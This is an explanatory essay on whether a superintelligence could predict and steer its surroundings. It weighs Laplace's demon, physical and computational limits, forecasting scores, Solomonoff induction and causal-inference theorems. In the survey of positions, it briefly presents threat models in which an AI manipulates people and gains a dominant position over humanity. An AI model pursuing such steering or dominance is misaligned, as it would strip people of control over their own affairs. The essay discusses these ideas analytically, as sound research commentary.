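# Could a superintelligence predict and manipulate everything around it?

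## What the claim says and what it would take

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, described an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every object, and can calculate with all of this information. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon. Laplace's reasoning relied on determinism, the view that each state of the universe follows from the one before it. He held that the path of a single molecule of air is as certain as a planet's orbit, and that the only difference is that people don't know the molecule's path.

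In some accounts, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, is close to the demon. It knows its surroundings almost completely, foresees what will happen, and steers people and events at will. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, offers one such image alongside its entry *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. It suggests picturing a hypothetical AI that wants only paperclips as a time machine that always outputs whatever leads to the most paperclips.

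Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, connect the picture directly to Laplace. They write that people often assume a superintelligence would have practically unbounded power, partly because they think a sufficiently intelligent agent could exploit the world's regularity in any domain. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, thinks this plainly confuses future AI with Laplace's demon. He argues that real systems have to learn about objects and people "one domain at a time", at the pace of physical events.

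### What counts as superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines artificial superintelligence as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. AlphaGo doesn't qualify because it is superhuman only at the board game Go. The report compares a superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole research field, who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. A superintelligence would reliably outperform that group in perhaps a tenth of the time.

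This definition compares a machine with people and does not require certainty. The same researchers state that superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Even AIXI, which they describe as the theoretical maximum of intelligence, falls short of the demon. AIXI is a mathematical agent that achieves the best possible average performance over all computable tasks, though no computer can run it exactly. It starts out not knowing which world it is in, assigns a probability to every computable possibility, and updates those probabilities as observations arrive. It therefore makes mistakes, though fewer on average than any other learner would.

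### Three claims in one picture

The idea that a superintelligence could predict and manipulate everything around it combines three claims. The first, omniscience, is that it would have no uncertainty about any future event in its environment. The second, superior prediction, is that it would forecast far better than people do. The third, steering, is that it could bring about the outcomes it chooses. Omniscience is by far the easiest to refute, but refuting it does very little to weaken the other two.

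Superior predictions need not be exact. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody should build a superintelligence, so they have no motive to play down its powers. Yet in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the book's online supplement, they say that even aliens with millennia more science than ours could not state the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. They add that we could not say in which direction the aliens' estimate would be wrong, because if we noticed a reason to expect a figure 10 percent too low, the aliens would have noticed it too and corrected for it.

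Arbital calls an agent epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict any directional bias in its estimates. The everyday example is a heavily traded stock market. Prices there are often wrong, sometimes badly, but almost nobody can reliably forecast 10 percent moves in large companies' shares a month ahead. A forecaster can therefore make mistakes even if nobody else can reliably do better. Most arguments about AI don't need a system to be this efficient. A reply on the same page objects that the safety problem doesn't change in kind when a machine becomes smarter than people in every way. That seems right, because a system that forecast much better than people in finance and military planning alone would matter a great deal.

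The chess program Stockfish can steer a game toward a win without knowing for certain what its opponent will play, because it needs only a good reply to whatever move the opponent makes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* that a person playing against Stockfish cannot predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win.

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* describes a deeper difference between the two abilities. Predictions are all judged against the same reality, so two excellent forecasters with the same information will tend to agree. Steering also depends on a goal, which can vary independently of skill, so two equally skilled generals can fight for opposite ends. In practice, the two abilities depend on each other, because choosing a good action takes some prediction, and good prediction takes planned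 action, such as designing an experiment and ordering stronger magnets when the first ones turn out too weak.

Heninger and Johnson's essay is meant to challenge the assumption of "ample headroom" above human ability, but it mainly argues against omniscience. One commenter objected that an AI equal to ten trillion unusually smart people, each running at a hundred times human speed, would not be omniscient but would still be enormously more capable than humanity. Heninger and Johnson grant that many tasks have ample headroom, but argue that some important ones don't.

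### The steps from data to action

In *Living Together*, Neil Lawrence (2017) divides the requirements in Laplace's sentence into a modelling problem, a data problem and a computation problem. A machine meant to influence the world as well as predict it has to complete two more steps, for a total of five.

1. Observe. The machine needs the present state of whatever it wants to predict. This is the data problem. Newton's laws describe how a ball bounces, but nobody can say where the ball will be next without knowing where it is now. Lawrence's view is that any real intelligence lacks almost all the data, almost all the time.
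2. Learn causes. The demon comprehends "all the forces by which nature is animated". Everyone else works with models, which are simplified stand-ins for the real system. An agent that means to act also has to know what its own interventions would change, which is more than knowing what usually goes with what.
3. Compute. Even with full data and a perfect model, the number of calculations can grow exponentially, and the answer may arrive too late to be of use.
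4. Allow for reactions. Laplace's demon only watches, so this step is missing from the original. People who hear a prediction, or who notice that somebody is acting on it, may do something else. Lawrence comes near the point in adding communication to the list, because other agents alter the environment and it helps to understand their intentions.
5. Act. The machine needs some physical or social means of changing things, and it has to choose under whatever uncertainty remains.

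More intelligence doesn't entirely settle that last choice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that decision theory doesn't rank any of its standard rules as more intelligent than the others. A decision maker may maximize the average payoff, protect against the worst case, or minimize the largest possible regret. All three rules count as reasonable, and they can lead to different actions on the same evidence.

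Progress on one step doesn't carry over to the next. Lawrence cites an estimate that a full simulation of the human brain would take more than an exaflop (a billion billion operations per second), or about the combined power of the fifty fastest supercomputers of 2017. That hardware would not have produced the simulation, because nobody understood how the brain works, so there was no model to run.

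Lawrence also says Laplace meant the demon as a straw man, to show why people need probability. That is a little too strong, since Laplace clearly believed the universe is as regular as the demon requires. But he did think the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from such an intelligence, and the essay that describes the demon is about reasoning with incomplete knowledge. The human prediction he highlights is modest by comparison. After immense calculations of the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, Clairaut predicted that Halley's comet would return in about April 1759.

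The three claims depend on these steps to very different degrees. Omniscience requires every step to be perfect. Superior prediction only requires a machine to do better overall than people, who are also short of data, models and computing power. Steering can sometimes work with a poor forecast, if the machine can observe the result and adjust.

### Known limits, and how little they settle

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would bind any superintelligence. Set against the five steps, they fall as follows.

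| Limit | What it restricts | Steps it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | No signal travels faster than light. Erasing information costs a minimum amount of energy (Landauer's principle). Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation, and the Bekenstein bound caps the information that a finite region with finite energy can hold. | Observe, compute |
| Real time | The physical world runs at its own speed. Where simulations are too imprecise, as with weather, organisms, economies and societies, an experiment takes as long as it takes. Large simulations take time too. | Learn causes |
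| Physical manipulation | Finite space and energy do not allow every logically possible arrangement of matter. Building the ones they do allow takes time, energy and materials. | Act |
| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Knowledge is incomplete and every measurement has finite precision. Both facts limit prediction and control. | Observe, act |
| Complexity theory | Some problems demand so many steps as they grow that no practical computer finishes. These are often worst-case results, and approximate methods often do much better. | Compute |
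| Logic | Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem show that some questions have no general method of solution. | Compute |

The researchers caution that it is hard to infer from these limits whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. In their example, provably perfect chess requires searching a game tree too vast for any computer, so a superintelligence will never play it. This negative result is true but has almost no practical value, because programs with good heuristics play superb chess with modest computing power. A useful negative result would have to show that a problem is hard and also has no good approximate solution, and theorists know far less about that. For many problems, the only way to find out may be to devise approximations and run them. Some of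 the limits are also only conjectures. For example, nobody has proved that P differs from NP, which would mean that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check.

But the chess argument doesn't apply equally to every row of the table. Heuristics can replace computation, but they can't replace a measurement that nobody took. If two possible states of the world look identical to every available instrument, even the best program can only assign odds between them. The row on ignorance and observability is therefore the strongest objection to omniscience, particularly in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. Better instruments can push back this limit on prediction, but their precision is still finite.

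### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the usual measure for comparing a machine's probability forecasts with a person's. The forecaster gives each event a probability, and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster would score 0.

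A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 0.5 chance of heads misses by 0.5 whichever way it lands, so the score, which is the squared error, is always 0.25. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 when the coin lands heads and 0.64 when it lands tails, which averages 0.34. A forecast of 1 scores a perfect 0 on half the tosses and 1 on the rest, which averages 0.5. No forecast has a better expected score than 0.25, however intelligent the forecaster is.

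The general rule takes one line of algebra. If the event has a true chance $q$ given the available information, and the forecaster says $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ is the forecaster's own error, which skill can reduce to zero. The term $q(1-q)$ does not depend on $p$, so no forecaster can reduce it. This is the irreducible error, and the prediction ceiling is the accuracy reached when only this error is left. The irreducible error is 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.09 for a weighted coin that lands heads nine times in ten.

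Squared probabilities are hard to interpret, so *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, converts the Brier score into a Brier Index, $(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}) \times 100\%$. A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 50 percent on this index, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. The best possible forecaster of the weighted coin would score 70.

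The ceiling depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who had measured the coin's speed and spin as it left the thumb might comfortably beat 0.25, and Laplace's demon would score 0. Laplace made this point when he called probability relative partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge. A superintelligence could therefore predict better than people by making better use of the same information, up to the ceiling, or by collecting more information, which would raise the ceiling.

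### Who disagrees with whom

Prominent writers on both sides reject the idea that a superintelligence would be omniscient. The main camps disagree about how far people are from the limits of prediction and manipulation, and about what a machine could do with the extra ability.

- Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky, as *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes their position, hold that an AI could leap ahead quickly and gain a dominant position over humanity, for which Yudkowsky and Soares think it would need no omniscience.
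- Anderson and Lawrence, whom the same work sets against them, hold that the complexity of the environment limits prediction and therefore limits intelligence.
- The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, holds that the formal difficulty of computing problems is no reason to expect weak AI, because small advantages in intelligence can have outsized returns and extra resources can offset the difficulty.
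- Pinker holds that knowledge comes from testing explanations against reality, which faster computers do not speed up very much.
- Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reject the picture of an autonomous superintelligence in favor of AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they suspect that people already forecast about as well as the ceiling allows.

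## How much can be learned from limited data

No machine will ever have complete data about its surroundings, so what a superintelligence could predict and manipulate depends heavily on how much it can infer from limited data. The boldest well-known claim about this comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. He thinks an ideal reasoner could get very far towards working out the laws of physics from a few frames of video.

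### The argument from a few frames

In the story, the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are a thousand times more common than in our world. One night the stars begin to change, one per second, each getting brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. The timing lines up only when seen from Earth. People record the changes as a string of bits and start to analyse it.

1. The string has structure. Successive groups of 32 bits differ in only about 7 bits, and the pattern starts to repeat itself approximately at bit 16,385. This suggests a grid that is 512 groups wide.
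2. The grid looks like a picture of something. The stars stop after 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half, and scientists then have ten years to think about a single frame. Two theories survive. One is that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by a fixed local rule.
3. The scientists check that they aren't just fitting noise. They show bright students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' models predict the other 224.
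4. A second frame arrives. Its first 128 bits fit small movements in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predicted.
5. The third frame reveals accelerations and forces a major revision of the theory. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He argues that the laws of physics are not that complicated, and that mathematicians often invent the tools first, as Riemann did with the geometry that Einstein later needed. He therefore claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps as a less likely hypothesis than Newton's theory. Yudkowsky accepts that finite data limits what anyone can deduce, but he thinks people wrongly assume that the limit must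 be near human performance.

Yudkowsky decided what the message in his story "That Alien Message" meant, so the scientists' success at decoding it isn't evidence that real scientists would succeed. Even in the story, the scientists still had two theories after ten years of thought, and about two minutes of new data let them choose between the two. A later rerun of the post has a more modest summary, in which one or two video frames yield something like Galileo's law that falling objects accelerate at a constant rate.

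In the discussion *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, readers considered a program that had found physical laws in data. Yudkowsky agreed with a critic that it didn't support his claim, and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". Its programmers had told it to look for conserved quantities in a situation where they knew this would work.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

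Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) traces it to Epicurus's rule of keeping every theory that fits the data and Ockham's razor, the rule of preferring simpler theories. The first rule is useless without the second. A watch showing one o'clock fits the theory that it is one o'clock, but it fits equally well the theory that it is three o'clock and the watch is two hours slow.

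Solomonoff induction treats each theory as a computer program that generates observations and measures simplicity by the program's length. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A thousand 9s in a row has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. A typical string of a thousand random digits has no description much shorter than the string itself.

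Each program of length $L$ gets a starting weight of $2^{-L}$. The predictor then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrives, and its forecast is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. For example, a 110-bit program starts with $2^{-10}$, or 1/1,024, of the weight of a 100-bit program. If the longer program correctly predicts every bit while the shorter one treats each as a coin flip, their weights are equal after ten bits.

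In *Algorithmic probability*, Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007) describe these starting probabilities as universal "in some sense". The qualification matters because a program's length depends on the programming language. The *Treatise* notes that for any string, however complex, somebody could design a language in which its complexity is 1. Switching between two ordinary languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one into the other. This difference becomes irrelevant with unlimited data, but it can matter a lot when there are only three frames.

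AIXI, the theoretical agent from the previous section, also chooses actions. It uses the weighted programs as its world model, calculates the reward each plan would bring under each program, and picks the plan with the highest average. It needs no separate instruction to explore because, as Genewein and colleagues explain, it already values actions that resolve a useful uncertainty and so lead to more reward later. AIXI cannot represent a rival like itself, because it considers only computable environments and no computer can run AIXI. Recent work extends the theory to cover this case.

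### What the error bound promises

Solomonoff induction comes with a guarantee. Suppose that the observations are bits. Let $\mu_t$ be the true probability that bit $t$ is a 1, given everything before it, and let $M_t$ be the predictor's estimate. A theorem in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* states that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[(M_t-\mu_t)^2\right]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu),$$

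where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for the true environment. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total expected squared error over the whole infinite future is at most about 347.

This allows for about 1,386 forecasts that are off by 0.5, or about 35,000 that are off by 0.1. The limit depends on the program's length because a 1,000-bit program starts with a weight of $2^{-1000}$, and each time the predictor's forecast is off, the true program tends to gain weight relative to the others. Its share of the total weight can't rise above 1, so the predictor can make only a limited number of errors of a given size.

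If the environment has no randomness, the bound also limits the number of wrong guesses. A wrong guess means the predictor gave the correct bit a probability of at most one half, which is a squared error of at least 0.25. Dividing 347 by 0.25 gives a limit of about 1,386 wrong guesses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a matching figure of about 1.4 times the program's length.

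But the predictor converges on the true *probabilities*, which is much weaker than predicting the outcomes. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the example of a weather forecaster, whose stated chance of rain should be close to the true chance. If the true chance is 70 percent, the ideal predictor's estimate approaches 70 percent, which still leaves it uncertain whether it will rain. In terms of the Brier score, the error from the predictor's inaccurate probabilities goes to zero, but the irreducible error stays the same.

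The bound also doesn't limit when the errors happen. An environment can follow one simple rule for a billion steps and then switch to another, and the ideal predictor may be badly wrong at the switch.

Simple physical laws don't make the world easy to predict, because the environment's program must also account for the starting state. The equations of physics might fit in a few thousand bits, but they don't specify where each object is. If the program has to specify every detail of the starting state, it becomes enormous and the bound becomes very loose. Treating the details as random keeps the program short, but then the bound only guarantees that the predictor will match someone who knows the laws and the statistics.

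### What a bit of evidence can rule out

One bit of observation has two possible values, so $n$ bits can single out at most one of $2^n$ equally likely alternatives. Thirty-three bits can pick out one living person, because $2^{33}$ is about 8.6 billion, which is more than the world's population. Yudkowsky describes the same limit when he says that one more bit cannot be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability.

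Judged only by the number of bits, Yudkowsky's claim looks fine. One frame of the alien message has over four million bits, far more than anyone would need to pick out a short set of equations. But as Yudkowsky himself mentions, a bit carries no information about a quantity it doesn't correlate with.

In 2023, the computational physicist who writes as titotal argued in detail that more data does not always provide more useful information. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains no more useful information than one from a Game Boy camera. An observer can learn a great deal from the first few frames of a falling apple, including that there are objects, probably in three dimensions, and that they can accelerate. But the amount learned from each new frame falls quickly, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

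titotal also argues that falling apples point *away* from Newton's theory of gravity. The theory says that masses attract each other, but two apples on video fall side by side and don't move towards each other. For apples half a metre apart, the pull is about two trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes with about 0.02 newtons, ten billion times as much. Several other theories fit the same frames:

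- The camera is on an accelerating spaceship.
- The ground exerts a constant force on everything.
- Objects have some unseen property, like electric charge, that draws them to the ground.

The correct theory requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, which is a mark against it under Ockham's razor. General relativity is even harder to infer from a webcam pointed at an apple, because the webcam wouldn't record the evidence astronomers used to distinguish it from Newton's theory. That evidence was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and the bending of starlight near the Sun during an eclipse.

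Finally, titotal reveals that both example images, an apple and some grass, were computer graphics made with software that contained neither theory of gravity.

Real footage of an apple records shadows, colours and perhaps light bending through drops of water, as well as the apple's position. A reasoner might infer electromagnetism from the behaviour of light, and then relativity from electromagnetism. But an ordinary camera reduces the spectrum to three broad colour channels and adds noise, which removes most of the fine detail that physicists used.

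Part of the disagreement is about what it means to consider a hypothesis. Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every computable theory before it sees any data, so in that sense it considers general relativity before the first frame. titotal is asking whether the theory would have enough weight to be useful. In that sense, I think titotal is right about the apple, but we can infer little from this about a real superintelligence, which would start with every physics textbook. It would lack particular facts, such as what is in a locked drawer.

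*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) argues that, in general, intelligence can't replace data. A Bayesian predictor can improve in four ways: by computing its updates more accurately, computing them faster, starting from better prior probabilities, or getting better data. Accuracy has an upper limit, and speed depends on hardware. Benthall argues that a system can't use intelligence to improve its prior, because the prior is by definition whatever the system didn't learn from data. The remaining way to improve is to get better data, which the system has to collect.

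The point about priors is too strong for real systems. Unlike an ideal Bayesian, which has every hypothesis from the start, a real reasoner has to think of hypotheses, so it can improve its predictions without new data by finding a better theory of the old data. Real systems may have a lot of room to improve this way.

### How much data a room, a brain or the atmosphere holds

There is no standard figure for how much data a complete description of an environment would require, so the table gives rough estimates. The estimates use about 100 bits for the position and velocity of each molecule, and most could be off by a factor of ten.

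| | Every molecule, at one instant | A coarser description | What instruments deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room of 50 cubic metres | $10^{29}$ bits for the air alone | $5 \times 10^{11}$ bits, at 10 bits per cubic millimetre | $1.5 \times 10^{9}$ bits per second from one uncompressed high-definition camera, which sees only surfaces |
| Human brain | $4 \times 10^{27}$ bits | $4 \times 10^{15}$ bits, at 40 bits for each of 100 trillion synapses | $2 \times 10^{8}$ bits per second from an implant with a thousand electrodes |
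| Atmosphere | $10^{46}$ bits | $5 \times 10^{20}$ bits, at 100 bits per cubic metre of the lowest 10 kilometres | $10^{10}$ bits per day, from several hundred million weather observations |

The camera would have to run for more than two trillion years to produce as many bits as the first entry. The air molecules collide billions of times per second, so the description would be out of date almost immediately. Storage is also a problem, because a memory that kept each bit in a single silicon atom would need to be dozens of times larger than the brain it described.

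The coarser descriptions are much smaller. The one for the room is about 60 gigabytes, which fits on a phone and would be enough for a robot to find its way around. The one for the brain would fit in a small data centre, but nobody can collect the data for it from a living person. Researchers at Harvard and Google had to cut one cubic millimetre of human cortex into thin slices to image it, and the images took up 1.4 petabytes.

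Better sensors would narrow these gaps. So would better inference, because a good model can estimate many unmeasured quantities from measured ones, as weather services already do for places between their stations. The figures rule out omniscience by a huge margin, but they don't show that a superintelligence would lack the data it needs for any particular purpose.

### Whether the concepts are missing

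A system could also have enough data but lack the concepts to make sense of it. Genewein and colleagues call this possibility the abstraction barrier and credit the hypothesis to their coauthor Alexander Lerchner. Today's models learn mostly from text in which people have already turned the world into concepts. Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot discover fundamentally new concepts, and that discovering them requires an experiencing agent that connects symbols to physical reality.

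They imagine a modern model that learns from as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. If they are right, current models could be superhuman in speed and memory without going beyond human ideas.

Neil Lawrence suggests that machines might be worse than people at forming concepts. People can take in and pass on very little information compared with what their brains process, so they have to compress the world into simple abstractions. Machines with fast inputs and outputs may not be under the same pressure.

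One objection to Lerchner is that Newton's books were also pre-Newtonian. Lerchner can answer that Newton had eyes and hands as well, and this difference seems crucial. If concepts come from contact with the world, a system that learns from video, robots and simulations might acquire them too, and the barrier would apply only to learning from text. Solomonoff induction has no such barrier in principle, since its list of programs includes every computable concept. Genewein and colleagues add that large groups of AI systems might become superintelligent together even if each one stayed near human level.

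Recent mathematical results are evidence against the idea that AI can only repeat what people have written. AI systems have proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and have written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many in a form that a computer can check. Genewein and colleagues would still distinguish such results from inventing a new framework. They use the philosopher Margaret Boden's scale, in which creativity can combine familiar ideas, explore an existing space of ideas, or create a new one. They place most of AI's achievements, including new theorems, in the first two categories, and relativity in the third.

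Several groups want to test this directly. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose that experts choose a historical breakthrough and give an AI system all the knowledge from before it and none from after. *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes a similar, small-scale attempt by Michael Hla, using a model with 3.3 billion parameters and about 22 billion tokens (word fragments) of old text. Modern training sets contain trillions of tokens, so if such a model fails, the cause could easily be its small scale rather than missing concepts.

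In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues use a method that needs fewer resources. They rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical vocabulary and ask existing models to solve them. A model that has read about a discovery may still recognise it, which weakens the test.

Invented worlds avoid that problem, because nobody has written about their laws. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the British research agency ARIA, describes putting an AI system called Albert into five simulated worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference, each with hidden rules unlike those on Earth. Success rose sharply with models from the preceding six months, but varied a lot between models and between worlds. This is good evidence that AI can find rules it has never read, but weaker evidence about new concepts, because people wrote the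 rules and may have used familiar ideas. Albert could also run experiments, which gave it an advantage over anyone watching an apple through a webcam.

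## Why watching is not enough to learn causes

Albert, the AI system that ARIA put into invented worlds, could change things and see what happened. A system that only forecasts can often manage without that ability, but one that manipulates its surroundings needs to predict the effects of its own actions, including actions nobody has yet tried in those circumstances. Records of what happened without intervention can be a bad guide to those effects. For example, a falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down won't cause one.

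### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about the world into three levels.

- Seeing: what does a symptom tell a doctor about the disease? The notation is $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of $y$ among the cases where $x$ happened by itself.
- Doing: if I take an aspirin, will my headache go away? The notation is $P(y \mid do(x))$, the probability of $y$ when somebody sets $X$ to $x$ from outside. This is an intervention.
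- Imagining: I took an aspirin and my headache went away, but would it have gone anyway? This is a counterfactual question. No experiment can answer it directly, because nobody can both take and not take the same aspirin.

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) use a made-up medical example to show that questions at different levels can have different answers. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug saves every resistant patient who takes it and kills every other patient who takes it. High blood pressure occurs only in resistant patients, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure.

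In the records, 74 percent of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32 percent of those who didn't. But if everyone took it, only 25 percent would survive, compared with 40 percent if no one did. The drug looks good in the records because doctors give it mainly to the people it helps. Only about 2 percent of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken it. A forecaster could use these records to predict quite well who will survive, but an official who relied on them and gave everyone the drug would cause more deaths than one who withheld it.

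### Two worlds with the same data

A smaller example shows why more data doesn't fix this. $X$ and $Y$ are each 1 half the time and 0 the other half, and they agree in 90 percent of cases. At least two different worlds would produce these data.

| | $X$ causes $Y$ | A hidden factor drives both |
|---|---|---|
| How $X$ gets its value | A fair coin | Copies a hidden fair coin |
| How $Y$ gets its value | Copies $X$ 90% of the time | Copies the hidden coin 90% of the time |
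| Chance that both are 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Chance that they disagree | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chance that $Y$ is 1 after someone *sees* that $X$ is 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that $Y$ is 1 after someone *sets* $X$ to 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In the hidden-factor world, setting $X$ to 1 does nothing to the hidden coin, so $Y$ is still 1 half the time.

Every pair of values is as likely in one world as in the other. An observer who starts out thinking the two worlds equally likely will still think so after a billion pairs. Even the ideal predictor of the previous section could favour one world only because that world's program was shorter. The observer can still forecast $Y$ from $X$ with a Brier score of 0.09, which is the irreducible error. So a machine can predict as well as possible and still not know what would happen if it acted.

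A short experiment can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose someone sets $X$ to 1 twenty times. If $Y$ comes out as 1 in eighteen of them, the odds are about 1,600 to 1 that $X$ causes $Y$. If $Y$ comes out as 1 in only ten, the odds are about 27,000 to 1 in favor of the hidden factor.

### What the causal hierarchy theorem proves

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this problem is typical. They describe the world with a structural causal model, a list of mechanisms. Each mechanism sets one variable from some of the others and from background factors outside the model. An intervention on $X$ replaces the mechanism for $X$ with a fixed value and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged.

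Their causal hierarchy theorem states that the three levels stay distinct for almost every such model, so complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the next level open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between seeing and doing there are no exceptions. Every model has a counterpart that produces the same passive data but responds differently to some intervention. More computing power doesn't help, because the data don't contain the answer. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, reach a similar result by a different mathematical route. They find that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, a technical term for a negligibly small set.

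The theorem rules out learning all the effects of interventions from passive data alone, but people rarely have only passive data. Bareinboim and colleagues say explicitly that it is not a general impossibility result for causal inference. Bareinboim (2025) describes causal inference as an engine that takes a question, some assumptions and some data, and returns whether the assumptions and data are enough to answer the question.

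The drug example shows how much an assumption can add. Suppose an analyst knows that doctors consider only blood pressure when they prescribe. Among patients with the same blood pressure, it is then a matter of chance who gets the drug, so the analyst can compare like with like. All the treated patients with high blood pressure survive, and so do about 1.6 percent of the treated patients without it. About 23.75 percent of all patients have high blood pressure, so if everyone took the drug, the share who survived would be

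$$0.2375 \times 1 + 0.7625 \times 0.0164 \approx 0.25.$$

The analyst got the right answer without an experiment. But if doctors also considered something nobody wrote down, the same calculation could be badly wrong, and the analyst might not be able to tell from the records.

Passive data can narrow the answer even without such assumptions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) builds on older methods that put bounds on the answer. In the example with $X$ and $Y$, both are 1 in 45 percent of cases, and setting $X$ to 1 would change nothing in those cases. In the half of cases where $X$ would otherwise have been 0, $Y$ could be either 0 or 1 after the intervention. The chance that $Y$ is 1 after the intervention must therefore lie between 0.45 and 0.95, which is a wide range but excludes a chance of 0.2.

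A superintelligence would also start with far more than passive data. Scientific papers report the results of many experiments, and people often write about what they did and what happened next. The theorem matters most for questions that nobody has tested, such as the effect of a new policy or how a particular person would respond to a new message.

### Whether capable agents must know causes

Two theorems from Google DeepMind count against the idea that a sufficiently capable AI could get its way without knowing causes. That idea fits with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from acting and perceiving without any internal representation.

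Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it can decide well under a large enough range of interventions. If the agent's decisions are always the best possible, the model is exact. In their setup, the agent observes some facts, makes one decision and receives a score. Someone then intervenes on the environment and tells the agent what has changed, and the agent has to decide well without retraining, like a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment.

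The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. It mixes interventions in different proportions until the agent's preferred decision changes, and the probabilities can be calculated from the points where it changes. For example, after someone sets $X$ to 1, a good gambler would risk up to 9 dollars to win 1 dollar by betting that $Y$ is 1 if $X$ causes $Y$, but would risk only 1 dollar if a hidden factor drives both. Anyone who watches the gambler bet can therefore work out whether $X$ causes $Y$ or a hidden factor drives both.

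The theorem makes two strong assumptions. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable that affects its score, and its decision must not affect the environment. The second assumption fits a system that classifies images or diagnoses patients, but not one that runs a factory. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to systems that do affect their environment. An agent that makes larger errors may miss the weaker causal links.

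Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents that do change their surroundings. A world model here is a set of estimates, one for each probability $p$ that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. They assume that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in;
- the probabilities don't change over time;
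- every state is reachable from every other;
- the agent doesn't choose at random, and on every goal with up to $n$ steps its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Anyone who can query such an agent can then extract an estimate of each $p$ from its choices, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition that happens half the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ that can handle goals of 101 steps must encode the probability to within about 0.075. If it can handle goals of 10,001 steps, it must encode the probability to within about 0.0075.

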